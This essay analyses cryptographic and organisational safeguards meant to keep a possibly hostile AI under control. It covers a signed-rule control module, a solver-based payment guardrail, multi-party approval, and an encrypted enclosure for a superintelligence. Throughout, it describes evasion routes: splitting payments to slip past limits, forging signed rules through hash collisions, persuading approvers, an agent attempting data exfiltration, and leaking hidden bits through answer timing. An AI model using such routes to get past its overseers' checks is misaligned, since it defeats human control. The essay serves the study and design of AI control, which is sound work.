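Keeping the key in a special chip doesn't stop an attacker from misusing it. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang et al., 2025) proposes a module that stands between an AI and the equipment it controls, such as a car's brakes and steering. The module compares each command with rules that officials have digitally signed, and replaces a forbidden command with a safe one. Each official's private key stays in a chip that can only generate the key pair, give out the public key, and sign any hash it receives. Software can't copy the key out of the chip. But the chip can't check which file a hash came from, so a compromised computer could show the official one set of rules and send the chip the hash of another. The proposal deals with this by keeping the signing computer offline and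 having it verify its own software when it starts. Protection against the substitution therefore depends on those precautions, not on the secrecy of the key.

The service can also refuse some requests, and its rules then determine how much harm an agent can do. If it rejects any payment above 1,000 but keeps no running total, an agent can move 99,900 in 100 payments of 999. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this temporal splitting and describes a checker built to stop it. The agent must state each action as logical and arithmetical conditions, and a solver tests whether these are consistent with fixed safety rules before the action runs. In a financial transfer task, the checker let no attack through and blocked no legitimate payment, and the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. In a second test, an agent tried for 12 rounds to move data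 out of a simulated company, then gave up, stating that it could not reach the goal.

Wu and colleagues hide nothing from the agent, which they assume is hostile, more capable than people, and fully informed about the rules and the solver. They also assume that it can act only through the checker, can't alter the checker or the rules, and gains nothing from side channels. Their two tests are evidence that the rules were right for those tasks. The tests can't show how often an agent would find a way around the checker, because Wu and colleagues assume that it can't.

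### An action that needs several people

An organisation can require several people to approve an action. If the key to a payment system exists only as five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, an agent with two shares is no closer to producing a valid tag than an agent with none. But rebuilding the key for one payment exposes the whole key, as in Shamir's cheque-signing device.

A better arrangement gives each of the five people their own one-time authentication key and has the bank require three valid tags on the same order. Each approval covers only one order. An agent with two approvals must still guess a third tag, with a chance of at most 1/p per attempt for each person who hasn't approved. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar rule for changes to their safety rules, requiring signatures from any M of N authorised people, as in a parliamentary vote.

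The agent's best route is to persuade people. Suppose each person gives in with the same probability, and independently of the others.

| Chance that one person gives in | One keyholder | Any three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 17% |

The three-of-five rule helps a great deal against an agent that is weak at persuasion. It is worse than a single keyholder if the agent usually succeeds, because the agent can be refused twice and still get the three approvals it needs. Requiring all five is always safer against persuasion, but then one illness or one lost key stops the organisation from acting. The protection therefore depends on how persuasive the agent is, which may change as AI improves, even though the mathematics of the shares and tags stays the same.

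It is also doubtful that the approvers decide independently. If a forged instruction from the chief executive would convince either all five approvers or none of them, requiring five approvals is no safer than requiring one. Approvers also see only what they are shown, so if the agent wrote both the order and its summary, five honest people may approve something that none of them understands.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as side channels and argue that multi-party authorisation makes them harder to exploit. They note that persuasion is uncertain and that each attempt risks detection. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, quotes the full RAND report as concluding that AIvan's chance can "reliably" become "vanishingly small", but its writer is not sure. The writer cites role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky,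 who writes on AI risk, played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. He often succeeded, but not always. These were a few games between people, so they can't give a figure for the table above, but they are some reason not to assume that the chance of persuasion is low.

### Claims that cryptography can hold any intelligence

Wang and colleagues write that the guarantees of modern cryptography hold "regardless of an adversary's intelligence level", provided that its assumptions remain valid and the keys don't leak. The assumptions they name include the difficulty of factoring and of computations on elliptic curves. They conclude that even an infinitely intelligent AI could attack such a system only by trying every key.

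The proviso that factoring is hard undermines most of the claim. "Hard" could mean that no fast method exists or that nobody will find one, and the second depends on the adversary's intelligence. If a fast method exists, an infinitely intelligent adversary knows it. The paper also assumes as an axiom that each public key corresponds to exactly one private key, so an unbounded adversary can compute the private key from the public one. The guarantee therefore fails against the adversary that Wang and colleagues set out to defeat.

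Attackers also don't have to try every key, as the attacks on HAWK and LEA showed. There are about 10<sup>132</sup> possible primes for an 896-bit RSA key, but in September 2026 the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis, with Claude's help, broke an 896-bit challenge in about ten days on thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. On elliptic curves, the number of steps in the standard general attack is only about the square root of the number of keys.

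Some attacks don't need the private key. Google DeepMind's agents, working with the University of California, San Diego, and the French institute Inria, studied a kind of RSA signature that adds fixed data to a message before signing it. They showed that an attacker who controls about half of the block or more can forge a signature as easily as if the fixed data weren't there. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), the method is 1,600 times better than the best earlier attack on 1,024-bit keys, and it took less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. The agents also cut the average computing power needed for each further key by a factor of 30 when an attacker factors many 1,024-bit keys together.

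These results concern key sizes that standards have retired, and keys of 2,048 bits or more remain out of reach. Wang and colleagues recommend 3,072-bit RSA and two elliptic-curve schemes, none of which has been broken by a published attack. One of those schemes, ECDSA, often uses the P-256 curve, which Google and Mozilla are now abandoning. CNA reports that just over half of the web certificates issued in November contain a P-256 key. The record so far doesn't refute the design, but it has already undermined the argument that intelligence is irrelevant to it.

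The formal proof in *Governable AI* also assumes that hash functions have no collisions, meaning that no two files have the same hash. This can't be true, since there are more files than hashes. *Governable AI* defends the assumption on the grounds that a chance collision is astronomically unlikely, but a hostile AI would look for one on purpose. If it helped to draft the rules, it could prepare a harmless file and a dangerous file with the same hash and have the officials sign the harmless one, and their signature would also be valid for the dangerous one. The Flame malware, discovered in 2012, used a collision in the older hash function MD5 to forge a Microsoft certificate.

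One-time authentication codes would repair this part of the design. The officials and the module would share keys in advance and use a fresh one, a few hundred bits long, for each update of the rules. No advance in mathematics could then help an AI forge an update. The module would have to store secret keys, which a public-key design does not require, and the signatures that protect its operating system would also have to be replaced with one-time codes. Even then, the proof would cover only the origin of the rules. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks and assume that people can write rules good enough to keep every permitted command safe. In their experiment, a small OpenAI model had to find routes across simple grid maps. Alone, it succeeded on 90% of the smallest maps and 10% of the largest, and with the module it succeeded on all of them. This is evidence that the module corrects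 a poor planner, but the experiment did not test the module against anything trying to defeat it.

### Limits of information and physics

Vermeer and Heitzenrater rely on firmer limits, which come from computation, information theory and physics and differ in strength. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that the large amount of computation needed to solve large problems does not keep AI weak, partly because a small advantage in intelligence can bring large gains and an AI can draw on other resources. That argument applies to computational limits but not to a one-time pad, because computation cannot supply the missing key.

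Physics can also make information unavailable, even when nobody is withholding it. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that in chaotic systems tiny uncertainties grow until they determine large events, and that quantum physics prevents anyone from measuring finely enough to remove them. Some of the future is therefore unpredictable at any level of intelligence. For prediction, this limit is comparable to that of a one-time pad. But an agent that can act in the world can often do without a forecast, because it can see what happens and correct its course, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting the weather.

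People who doubt such limits often point to Venona. In one online discussion, a participant said it was mathematically impossible for an AI suddenly to crack all cryptography. Another agreed about one-time pads but replied that the NSA had read Soviet ones, and added that nothing known makes breaking AES impossible. Both replies are right. There is no known proof that AES is unbreakable, while the Soviet pads failed because of how they were made, and only where the printers had duplicated pages.

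The reply on the Effective Altruism Forum extends the second point to most of RAND's safeguards. Isolating computers did not stop Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and manipulating people defeats both shielding and cryptography. The reply argues that nobody should expect a safeguard to stop a superintelligence if human attackers have already got past it. This does not refute the secrecy theorems, but it is a strong objection to any plan that relies on people never making mistakes. The reply also lists things that no key protects at present, including food and water supplies and hackable cars, and an agent that wanted to do harm could target those.

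### A perfectly secret enclosure

One forum proposal uses the one-time pad to protect people from an AI's words. The AI would run as an encrypted program on a machine that computes without decrypting, and its output would leave the machine only as ciphertext. People outside the machine would hold the key. Anyone without it would be in the position of an eavesdropper, so the output could not persuade or instruct them.

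The proposal relies on Min Liang's 2013 scheme for quantum computers, which combines perfect secrecy with computing on encrypted data. But the machine that does the computing needs the secret key, so the key would be right beside the AI. Li Yu, Carlos Pérez-Delgado and Joseph Fitzsimons proved in 2014 that a perfectly secure scheme able to run any computation without the key needs exponentially growing resources. Computing on secret shares is another option that works on ordinary machines, as long as the AI can't get the contents of too many of them.

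The proposer worries more about physical leaks than about the mathematics. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Telephone noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed spikes whenever a one-time-tape machine called the 131-B2 was working, and the message could be read from those spikes. The proposer thinks there is about a 95% chance that a superintelligence would find some flaw in the enclosure, even if thousands of cryptographers had approved it, but considers the remaining 5% chance worth having.

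A commenter asked why anyone would run an AI whose output nobody may read, and how its operators would know whether it had worked. The proposer accepted the objection, explaining that the enclosure is meant only to be better than running a superintelligence in the open, not to make one useful. The proposer would not approve building one even with no output at all. Everyone else who builds an AI wants something from it, so in practice they have to decide how many bits to decrypt.

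An output of n bits can select one of 2<sup>n</sup> messages. The proposer considers 2<sup>16</sup> bits (8,192 characters of text) far more than an AI would need to persuade somebody to release it, and suspects that even 256 bits (32 characters) would be too many. With a single bit, the AI can choose only between two responses that its operators have prepared, and they can make sure both are acceptable. But operators who take one yes-or-no answer a day have received 256 bits after 256 days. If the AI can also choose the second at which an answer appears within a 17-minute window, each answer carries about ten more bits, unless the machine holds every answer until a fixed time.
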